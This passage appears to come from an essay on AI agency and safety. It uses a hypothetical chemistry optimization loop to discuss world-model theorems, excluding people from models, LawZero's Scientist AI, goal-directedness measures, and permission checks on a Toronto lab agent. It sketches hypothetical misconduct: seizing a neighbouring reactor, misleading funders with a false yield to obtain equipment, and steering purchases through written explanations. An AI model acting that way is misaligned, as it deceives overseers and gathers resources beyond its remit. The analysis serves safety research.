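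Trial and error needs only an available action and a score that reflects its benefit. The search that produced the evolved radio used no model. Long sequences are much harder to find this way if the score improves only at the end. Suppose taking over the reactor next door requires three commands in the right order, the software can send all three in one slot, and the yield changes only if all three are correct. With 100 options for each command, there are a million possible sequences, and at 12 a week the loop would need about 1,600 years to try them all. If each correct command raised the score by itself, 300 attempts would be enough, and they would take 25 weeks.

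A limited model thus prevents planning but only slows trial and error, and much of the delay comes from how long real experiments take. A simulation that tried a thousand sequences a second would finish the million sequences in about 17 minutes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the difficulty of trial and error as a reason to equip general-purpose agents with models of the world, since real environments may not offer easy resets or accurate simulators.

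### What a capable planner has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much a planner can improve while representing budgets and people no better than the Gaussian process does. The paper considers an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability P of leading from one given state to another. The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. The agent has a regret of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to depth n, is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

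The theorem states that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch what it does can estimate each P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a laboratory agent can ask the chemist for money, and the chemist grants 80% of requests. The agent must make ten requests and commit beforehand to one of two outcomes, either at most k approvals or more than k. When k is 7, a perfect agent chooses "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. When k is 8, it chooses "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. From this switch, an observer can infer that the chemist grants about eight requests in ten, without asking the agent for a prediction or looking inside it. The agent's behaviour therefore contains a model of the chemist, at least of how often the chemist grants requests.

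| True probability P | Regret δ | Goal depth n | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 11 | 19 points |
| 80% | 10% | 101 | 6 points |
| 80% | 50% | 101 | 8 points |
| 1% | 10% | 101 | 1.5 points |

The length of an agent's goals matters more here than how reliably it achieves them. An agent that achieves long goals only half as often as the best possible agent must still have a fairly accurate model. But it may have learned nothing about rare events, because the permitted error in the last row is larger than the probability of the event.

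Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The paper's second theorem concerns myopic agents, which only have to reach a goal on the very next step. Such an agent can be optimal even if we can't infer any limit on any P from its choices. For example, if it always picks one solvent over another, that shows at most that the first is more likely to succeed, and the first could still have any success rate. The flow reactor's loop plans only one run ahead, so by this theorem it need not contain a model of the world, and it has a model of yields because its programmers built one in.

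Two papers from 2026 extend the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires a regret below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two outcomes could achieve half the best possible rate and reveal nothing. For the chemist who grants 80% of requests, the new bound is about 7 percentage points when the regret is 10% and the goals involve 100 requests. The goals in this proof refer to the true state of the world, and Cifuentes points out that if they refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing what lies behind its observations. Laboratory objectives often refer only to observations, since the loop receives the detector's reading and not the yield itself.

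*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. An agent that sees only part of the state can achieve low regret only if its memory separates histories that call for different bets. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

An agent doesn't need to model the chemist if it is good only at goals inside the reactor. AlphaFlow, for example, planned four injections ahead with models of a droplet, and none of its goals depended on a purchase. But an agent that reliably meets long-horizon goals involving the chemist's approval must have the approval rate encoded in its behaviour, even if it never sees the budget records.

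The theorems are less useful for checking that an agent lacks a model, because they establish only the minimum it must represent. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good model but poor planning could fail their assumptions, and the method might then not recover the model. A laboratory that finds no trace of a purchasing model in an agent's choices therefore can't conclude that the agent has none.

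### Leaving things out on purpose

Several writers have proposed ignorance as a deliberate safety measure. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way, and would not want to lift the restriction if it could modify itself. Yudkowsky explains that such an AI would be hard to build because facts are connected. If designers stopped an AI from modelling your basement, but it predicted everything else in the world very well, it would probably construct something equivalent to a model of the basement anyway. Similarly, it is hard to imagine a good mathematician who can multiply 3 by 111 but never learns whether 333 is prime.

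The flow reactor could have the same problem. Suppose a technician refills the bottles every Monday, and fresh reagents add five percentage points to the yield. The designers delete every mention of staff from the data but keep the date of each run. A sufficiently flexible surrogate model will use the weekly cycle to predict yields, so it will indirectly represent the technician's effect even though it has no variable for the technician. Deleting the dates as well would make the predictions worse.

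Yudkowsky replies that a good enough exclusion would serve most practical purposes. This seems right for the weekly cycle, which would help a planner schedule its runs but not persuade the technician of anything.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue specifically for leaving people out of the model. One reason is that human judgment then provides a more independent check. If software with no model of chemists proposes a recipe that looks good to a chemist, that is fairly strong evidence that the recipe is good. If the software can predict what chemists approve of, it may have found a recipe that merely looks good. They compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge less well if the student has prepared by studying past papers. A model of human psychology would also make it easier for the software to manipulate people or hide activity from them. Leaving people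 out would also make mistakes in the code less dangerous, since an objective about solving puzzles does less harm with its sign reversed than an objective about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the check is never fully independent. When people reject strange designs and repair the software that produced them, they select for designs that pass inspection, much as a chemist who compares optimizers selects for those that produce impressive campaigns. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from software that models its judges directly.

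*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal that applies the idea to a powerful general system. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it represents nothing else. The system might bring great benefits, such as cures for major illnesses, but it could not help align other AI systems, because that would require it to model people.

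Hubinger does not think the restriction makes the system's goal safe. The best possible solver of technical problems, like Minsky's theorem-proving machine, would probably still have instrumental goals that conflict with people's. The hope is that a system without models of people would be easier to keep from acting on such goals. However, a model limited to technical subjects could build another model without that limit. Hubinger suggests either preventing the system from running its own internal searches or ensuring that any such search is myopic. The flow reactor's software cannot build another model because none of its 96 outputs is a program.

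A more general objection is that scientific data contain information about the people who collected them. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. The library of kinase drugs that Hickman and colleagues used shows which compounds chemists had tried to make, and so something about what they found interesting or affordable. Such patterns would remain in a larger collection even if names and funding statements were removed.

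A Gaussian process fitted to 20 reaction yields will not infer that funding agencies exist, but a system trained on most of the chemical literature might, and it would need fewer clues as it became more capable. Leaving out data about people may therefore keep a model from representing them today but fail to do so after an upgrade, even if nobody adds such data.

### A broad model without an aim

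The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organization LawZero take nearly the opposite approach. They want an AI that models as much as possible, including people, but has no goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. The design is meant to combine high intelligence with limits on the other two.

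| System | What it models | What it optimizes | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow reactor's loop | Yields of 96 conditions | Yield | Settings |
| STEM AI | Technical subjects, but not people | Success at technical problems | Solutions |
| Scientist AI | Anything people can state in language, including human behaviour | Accuracy of its predictions | Probabilities, with explanations |

The design pairs a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, with an estimator, which judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral. Its training data separate facts from claims, a distinction that was central to the dispute over the A-Lab's materials. If a laboratory's software recorded that a synthesis had succeeded, the data would show only that the software reported a success, and the estimator would have to infer whether the material had formed.

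The training must also be what LawZero calls consequence-invariant, meaning that no update may depend on whether a prediction led to good or bad results in the world. Some predictions affect what they predict, and an estimator could learn to choose predictions that help make themselves true. To prevent this, LawZero's researchers would ask it only hypothetical questions, such as how probable an event would be if the estimator gave a particular answer. They describe getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem.

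*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took wrong answers to 30 questions, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong in the required direction, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent, but a single learned habit could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a habit could arise only by accident, because nothing in the training rewards it. Their proof therefore depends on assumptions about training as well as on dangerous predictors being rare.

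Like LawZero's Scientist AI, the Gaussian process in the flow reactor has no goal by LawZero's standard, because the software fits it to measured yields and does not reward it for predicting high ones. The loop's goal comes from the acquisition function, which uses the predictions to choose experiments. The loop would therefore still optimize yield if a Scientist AI replaced the Gaussian process. If the software could also order equipment and scored results over whole weeks, it could use the Scientist AI to predict the effect of a second reactor and then order one.

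The replacement would also break one of LawZero's conditions. In a closed loop, predictions determine which experiments run, and the results train the next version of the model. Bengio and colleagues rule out this feedback and require a fixed dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the Scientist AI runs no experiments and has no drive to settle open questions. If two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them, whereas the robot scientist that worked on yeast would have run an experiment to distinguish them.

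Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people or everything that might happen when the predictor is part of an agent. When it is part of an agent, their main protection is to use the predictor as a guardrail. Before the system acts, the predictor estimates how much the action would raise the odds of specified harms, and the system blocks the action if the increase is above a threshold.

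The limits that prevent the Gaussian process from being used to plan a takeover of the reactor next door also prevent it from predicting that a command would ruin the neighbours' experiment. A model broad enough to predict that harm would also be broad enough to help plan it, so a laboratory that adds one as a guardrail has to control how the rest of the software uses its predictions.

### Broader surrogates with the same 96 settings

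Twenty runs provide very little data, which gives laboratories an ordinary reason to want broader surrogate models. A laboratory can pretrain the surrogate on records of many earlier reactions, then adjust it to the results of the new one. It can also ask a language model for a first guess at each yield. The Gaussian process then models only the difference between the guess and the measurement, so a bad guess matters less as results come in. Language models can make such guesses because, as Zhu explains, their training text describes many actions and their consequences, and learning to predict that text can produce an implicit model of the world.

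The effect on the choice of experiments can be large. When the best yield so far is 62%, a condition unlike any tested, with a predicted yield of 40%, has an expected improvement of only about 0.5 points. If a language model was trained on reports that similar reactions work well under that condition, the prediction might rise to 70%, give or take 10 points. The expected improvement would then be 9.2 points, and the loop would probably run the condition next.

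The broader model can prevent the ordinary loop's accidental purchase of a second reactor if the loop plans only one run ahead. A language model would predict a yield of zero for the order, with little uncertainty, so the loop would never place it. A loop that plans over the whole week could use the same knowledge to place the order deliberately.

If the outputs are still the original 96 parameter vectors and the loop plans one run ahead, what the language model has learned about suppliers or budgets makes little difference, because only its predicted yields and their uncertainties reach the acquisition function. A hidden aim acquired in training could bias those predictions, but it could directly change only which of the 96 conditions the loop chooses. The settings may still be hazardous. In a search over molecules, for example, better knowledge of biology could lead the loop to more potent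 compounds.

Over a long horizon, a loop that chooses only experimental settings could still acquire equipment by influencing people. In the earlier example, a by-product makes a condition that yields 60% read as 75%, and the ordinary loop may choose it by mistake. Suppose instead that the loop maximizes yield over several years, and its surrogate can predict both the false reading and a funder's response to it. If the funder will pay for a second reactor once the laboratory reports 75%, the loop could choose the flawed condition to get the reactor, even though it still outputs only a solvent, a temperature and an amount of catalyst. A loop with an ordinary Gaussian process as its surrogate could not plan this, because the surrogate has no variable for the detector's error or the funder.

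Language models also make it tempting to add a second kind of output, a written explanation of why the software chose a condition, which chemists often want. If the model writes in its explanation that a second reactor would finish the campaign by Friday, the chemist may order one. The software can then influence purchases through what it writes, even if the program that controls the pumps still accepts only 96 settings.

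## Whether the loop counts as a goal-directed agent

Researchers disagree about what makes something an agent. If the loop is not one, its failure to order a second reactor could be explained without analyzing its parts, because something without goals has no use for means of achieving them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites the distinction Wooldridge and Jennings drew in 1995 between a weak and a stronger notion of agency. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the surroundings, and initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. The reactor's loop works unaided, responds to every reading and chooses its own experiments, but it interacts with no other agents, and nobody would say it has obligations.

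Later definitions are precise enough to apply to the reactor, and their verdicts differ.

### Adapting to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

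Suppose a campaign ends with the recipe "third solvent, 100 °C, 2% catalyst", and the chemist programs the pumps to repeat it. If a new starting material reacts best at 60 °C, the pumps will still run the reaction at 100 °C, so the fixed recipe is not an agent. The loop would run its 20 experiments on the new material and probably end up near 60 °C, so it passes the test for an agent.

A thermostat by itself fails the test because it does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat passes only when considered together with the process that designed it. Most software trained by reinforcement learning likewise passes only together with its training process, because the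 policy stops adapting when training ends.

The loop can adapt to new chemistry without its designers' help, but not to every fault in the detector. If the detector reported 100 minus the yield, the loop would search for the conditions with the lowest yield, because they would give the highest reading. A chemist who knew of the fault would reverse the sign of the reading. The loop is therefore directed at a high reading, and is directed at a high yield only in combination with the chemist.

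Kenton and colleagues have a formal test for this distinction. To find out whether a system values something for its own sake, an experimenter cuts the link between that thing and everything it affects, lets the system learn about the cut, and then checks whether changing the thing still alters the system's choices. If the loop learned that the detector returned the same number whatever was in the tube, a change in the chemistry would no longer alter its choices, so the yield is only a means to the reading. This result depends on which variables the modeller includes, and the same test would identify the yield as the goal if the reading were left out.

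The test also applies to equipment. Suppose the experimenter can make a second reactor add either eight runs to the week or none. The ordinary loop will choose the same settings in both cases. A loop with the 97th option, a week's horizon and a good model of deliveries would order the reactor only if it added runs. Both loops are agents by this definition, but only the second adapts its choices to how many runs a reactor would add.

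### Agent or device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated a system as an agent when the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has goals. The easiest way to predict a game-playing computer, for example, is to assume that it wants to win, but Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than assuming that it wants to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation.

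An observer compares two families of hypotheses. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is cold, start heating". An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. Let M_a be the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, gave to the behaviour the observer saw, and M_d the same for the devices. If the two families start out equally likely, then

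P(agent) = M_a / (M_a + M_d)

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent hypotheses explained its path about 940 times as well as the device hypotheses. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses explained its path more than 200 million times as well as the agent hypotheses. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

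Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. Suppose the frozen recipe happens to be the best of the 96 conditions for some new material. An agent that wanted a high yield and knew the chemistry would run that condition every time. A device that always repeats one condition could be repeating any of the 96, so it has a 1 in 96 chance of repeating this one. The method therefore gives odds of 96 to 1 that the recipe is an agent, although the pumps are only following a stored instruction. Watching it for longer does not help, because both hypotheses predict the same repetition.

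Their other objection is that the comparison can settle very little when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because describing the behaviour directly is then about as short as naming a goal that would explain it. If the chemist allowed only two conditions, the odds in the same example would be 2 to 1.

The ordinary loop is harder to classify than the recipe. Saying that it is trying to find a high yield in few runs is far shorter than a table of what it would do after every possible set of results, which favours the agent explanation. But its program is also short, since it only fits the model, scores the candidates and runs the highest-scoring one. Dennett's thermostat is a similar borderline case, because a rule and a goal describe it about equally simply. An observer with the loop's code could predict every setting exactly, while one without the code would do better to assume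 that the loop is looking for high yields.

This verdict can change even if what the loop can do stays the same. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network in AlphaGo that proposes moves. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it mechanically would take a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Replacing the reactor's Gaussian process with a large neural network would likewise make the loop look more like an agent, but the loop could still send only 96 settings.

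### Six properties

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) looks at how a system reaches its decisions instead of how it behaves. Ngo starts with Evan Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. The reactor's loop fits this definition closely, because it scores 96 vectors with a written formula. But Ngo thinks the definition misses an important difference between simple optimizers, such as the procedure that trains neural networks, and planners such as people, so he proposes six properties that a system can have to varying degrees.

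| Property | The reactor's loop |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None, since the surrogate model has no variable for the software |
| Planning: considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | Very little: 96 plans of one run each |
| Consequentialism: choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes, but for one predicted outcome |
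| Scale: sensitivity to distant and long-term effects | Almost none: the next run in a 5 ml tube |
| Coherence: working as a whole towards one plan | High, since a single formula makes every choice |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | Some: results change the next choice, but not the list or the formula |

Ngo says that a calculator probably has none of these properties and that a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. The loop is about as goal-directed as the navigator. A loop that plans ahead, as AlphaFlow did over four injections, ranks higher on planning and slightly higher on scale, but no higher on self-awareness.

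Ngo calls the list a starting point, not a complete account of agency. The list is useful here because a low score on one property reflects something specific about how the loop works. The high score for coherence is less informative, since a program with one formula and one output has few ways to be incoherent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. Under their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it optimizes that function.

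An agent can pursue a goal badly, so the measure needs a prediction for every level of competence. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This builds in a level of success and nothing else. For a single decision, that policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(βU(d)), where U(d) is the option's expected utility. When β is zero, the choice is completely random. A large positive β nearly always selects the best option, and a large negative β the worst. The score uses the β that best predicts what the system really does, and subtracts what random guessing would achieve:

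MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|))]

Here |dom(D)| is the number of options at decision D, and π_β(D) is the probability that the policy with that β assigns to the option the system chose. The sum covers all decisions, and E is an average over the system's behaviour. In a sequence of decisions, U(d) must also account for later rewards.

In their example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between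 two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because always missing the cheese is no more likely to happen by chance than always getting it.

The highest possible MEG score is Σ ln|dom(D)|, which a system reaches if it always takes the only best option. For the flow reactor that is ln 96 ≈ 4.56 nats per run, or 91.3 for 20 runs. Empowerment has the same upper limit, because both limits come from counting the settings. If the frozen recipe is the single best condition, it scores the full 91.3, even though it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances tested, and does not test whether the behaviour would adapt.

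### Why exploration lowers the score

The learning loop does worse than the frozen recipe, because it spends runs on conditions that turn out to be poor. If the utility is 1 for each run of the best condition and 0 for any other run, the scores over 20 runs are as follows.

| Runs of the best condition | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 20 | 91.3 |
| 10 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

If measurements are exact, expected improvement never repeats a condition, so the ordinary loop could score at most 0.8. This utility is unusually strict because it gives credit only for the best yield. One that also gave credit for good yields would give the loop a higher score, since its later runs tend to cluster around promising conditions. But exploration would still lower the score. For example, the loop ran condition A, with a predicted yield of 60%, instead of condition B, with 63%, which looks like a mistake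 if we assume its goal is to get the highest yield from each run.

MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar drop in an experiment on a grid where a program has to walk past a cliff to a goal while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 nats when measured against the grid's reward. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, probably because a careless step beside a cliff can lose so much reward that a competent optimizer would rarely take one. When the researchers let a neural network search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the careless policy scored 26.1. Its behaviour was still quite predictable, but it fitted the grid's reward poorly.

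The loop's exploration should also be easier to explain under a different utility. If the modeller treats the yields as unknown and scores only the best yield found by the end of the campaign, an optimizer would explore too. If the utility is the expected-improvement score itself, the loop always picks the maximum and gets the full 91.3 nats, barring ties. That result means very little, because with a wide enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs.

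An easy goal also gives a low score. If k of the 96 conditions reach a target yield, a loop that always picks one of those k, but chooses among them at random, scores ln(96/k) per run. That is 3.87 nats if two conditions reach the target and 0.69 nats if half do. Success at an easy goal gives less evidence that the loop was optimizing for the target, because it would often have succeeded by chance.

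### Scores for the budget and the waste

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's goal-directedness score is zero for any utility its decisions cannot influence. If every policy gives the same average utility, the most random of them chooses uniformly among the options, so it predicts the system's decisions no better than guessing. Within a single campaign, none of the 96 settings changes the laboratory's equipment budget. The loop can therefore be directed at yield but not at the budget, whatever formula it uses to choose.

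Adding the 97th option removes this guarantee, because ordering a reactor costs money. But a single purchase provides very little statistical evidence of a goal, even if it matters a great deal to the laboratory. For a utility that counts orders, a loop that places one order in 20 choices scores about 0.8 nats out of a possible 91.5, whether it planned the order or placed it by accident.

The settings do affect the waste drum, so the score for toxic waste can be positive even if nothing in the software favours waste. If the condition with the best yield also produces the most toxic waste, the frozen recipe scores 4.56 nats per run for toxic waste, the same as for yield. The loop could also seem to be pursuing waste. The test by Kenton and colleagues separates the two goals, because the loop's choices would stay the same if the chemist changed which conditions produce toxic waste but left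 the yields alone. MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that such interventions could distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

Another of their theorems could help a laboratory spot long-term plans early. If decisions affect a later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system must look at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, Monday's choices can affect Friday's best yield only through the state of the laboratory on Monday evening, including its equipment, reagents and data. If an agent chose on Monday with Friday in mind, an inspector could in principle find evidence of it that evening. The guarantee is limited, because the inspector would have to measure all of those variables and the theorem considers every possible utility over them.

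MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals. A system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure may have a misleadingly low score. The score also depends on how finely the modeller describes the options. Recording only the reactor's solvent would reduce the options per run from 96 to four, and the maximum score from 4.56 nats to 1.39.

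### The case against an objective answer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In one example, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. No strategy is better than another, so a determined search and an aimless walk get the same score. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

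If a reaction gave no product under any condition, the loop would search as methodically as usual, but its MEG for yield would be zero. It would also be zero if all 96 conditions gave 70%. A score of zero can therefore result from the chemistry rather than the loop. The zero for the budget likewise shows only that the loop cannot affect the budget. Even if the software contained a formula that favoured spending, the score would remain zero until someone gave the software a way to spend.

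Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could tell which of several similar goals a system has. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the loop might be directed at the yield, the peak on the chromatograph or the number in the database. This objection seems less serious for a laboratory, where an experimenter can separate these goals. Inverting the detector's signal separates the yield from the reading, and editing the database separates the reading from the stored number. Such experiments can rule out the alternative goals that matter for a particular decision, though not every possible description of the goal.

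Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese because it has learned to look for something yellow. The loop's acquisition function is much easier to interpret than a network's weights, but it too refers only to readings, not to the yield itself.

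In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument, based on four conditions for agency. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each condition only after making some choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

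In the reactor's case, the agent could plausibly be the software alone, the software and the instruments, or the whole laboratory, including its chemists. Whether the agent acquires resources depends on which of these we choose. The software never buys anything, but the laboratory does, as when the builders of the first yeast robot bought its successor.

Whether the loop is adaptive also depends on the frame. Its settings change after every result, but the rule that turns results into settings never changes, so an observer will call the loop adaptive only if they don't require the rule itself to change. Attributing goals to the loop requires some further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C".

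Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames to later work. Their case is persuasive, and much of it is already accepted in two of the formal approaches. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the chosen variables, and MacDermott and colleagues say the same of their scores. Still, some frames can suit a given purpose better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the police can measure it because everyone agrees to use the road. People who run a laboratory and worry about purchases have good reason to include equipment and money among the variables, and to draw the boundary around the part they may leave unsupervised. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful tools, as long as their users state the assumptions.

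### "Not an agent" as an explanation

Whether the loop counts as an agent does not explain why it acquires no resources, because its behaviour and its classification often change independently. Under the definition by Kenton and colleagues, the ordinary loop is already an agent, yet it never orders a reactor. It would buy one if it had the option to order, a longer horizon and a better model, but its classification would stay the same. With the method used by Orseau and colleagues, replacing the Gaussian process with a large network makes the loop look more like an agent but does not lead it to buy anything.

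Ngo's list follows the loop's behaviour more closely. The loop scores low on self-awareness, planning and scale, and higher scores could make it more likely to seek equipment, if it had the means. But it scores low because its surrogate model leaves out the software and the laboratory, and because it considers only one run. The zero score for the budget likewise follows from the action space. These restrictions explain why the loop does not buy equipment, and calling it "not an agent" only summarises them.

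Saying that the loop is not an agent can also be falsely reassuring. A fixed recipe is not an agent, but running it can still fill a drum with toxic waste. Ngo notes that an AI system could gain power without aiming for it, for example because people hand it over. A laboratory could do this on a small scale by buying more reactors for software that does nothing to acquire them.

A verdict on agency could be informative in one situation. Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop and select for, and that it won't emerge from intelligence alone. If he is right, and a system's training never rewarded long plans, there is some reason to expect that the system will not make them in untested situations. That could be valuable for a large neural network, because nobody can read its restrictions off from its weights. The flow reactor's formula and its 96 settings are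 already written down, so the chemist learns nothing new from calling the loop a non-agent.

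## What changes when a language-model agent runs the laboratory

Laboratories have begun to use large language models as agents. The model reads the latest results, decides what to do next and calls tools to do it, such as a program that runs an instrument. Its restrictions are harder to identify than the flow reactor's.

The objective can stay the same when a language model runs the laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory that makes protein without living cells. The objective was to lower the cost per gram of protein, which an ordinary optimizer could also have pursued. The campaign cut that cost by 40% from the previous best and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed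 experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, it took two months and more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures.

The other parts of the loop can all become wider.

| Part | Flow reactor's loop | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Yield | Can be the same |
| Actions | 96 settings | Code, web searches, messages, instrument commands and perhaps orders |
| Horizon | One run | Up to a whole campaign |
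| Model | Yields of 96 conditions | Whatever its training text covers, including suppliers, budgets and people |

In theory, a yield objective does not stop a loop from buying a second reactor once its actions, planning horizon and model are less restricted. Language-model agents make it possible to check this on real systems, but comparing an agent with an ordinary loop is a poor experiment because all three restrictions change at once. If each can be either narrow or wide, there are eight combinations, and the comparison covers only two. If the agent ordered a reactor, we would not know which change had led to the order.

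Language-model agents also differ in their training, which may affect whether they ask for resources. A model that has read many accounts of laboratory life might ask for a second instrument because chemists do so when the queue gets long, without working out that the instrument would raise the yield. An agent that never asks might have learned in training to leave such decisions to people. The most useful cases are those in which designers widen some parts of the system and deliberately keep another narrow.

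### Twenty-eight wells in Toronto

In November 2026, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported such a case in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They gave an agent broad knowledge and many tools, but very few ways to act on an instrument. The reaction they chose joins pairs of p-toluidine molecules to make a dye. It needs an oxidant, and an unsuitable one uses up the starting material without making much dye.

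The agent proposed testing six oxidant systems, each in four amounts, with four control samples. Chemists reviewed the plan, and people pipetted the 28 mixtures by hand into the wells of a plate. The agent then had to find the well with the most dye, using a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, which measures the mass of the separated molecules. Each injection measured one well. The agent chose which well to measure next, interpreted the result and decided whether to repeat a failed measurement.

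The agent could also search the literature and the web, run Python code, read and write project records, and talk to the researchers in a shared chat room. Its access to the instrument was much more restricted. Before the campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the measuring method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. Software on the laboratory server and the instrument's computer then checked every request against those limits. The agent could not approve a campaign, delete records or alter the log of its own tool calls.

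In its main chat room the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests.

| Reason for the refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission | 1 |
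| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Most of these look like clerical errors or bad timing. The two attempts to create a campaign that already existed are a little more interesting, because a second campaign would have set a second group of limits on the same plate, and perhaps a second allowance of injections. A person would still have had to approve it, and nothing in the study suggests that the agent was seeking more injections. When the software refused the injection for lack of permission, the agent posted a request in the chat room and waited for the researcher. This was proper behaviour, but the agent's request also led a person to widen its powers.

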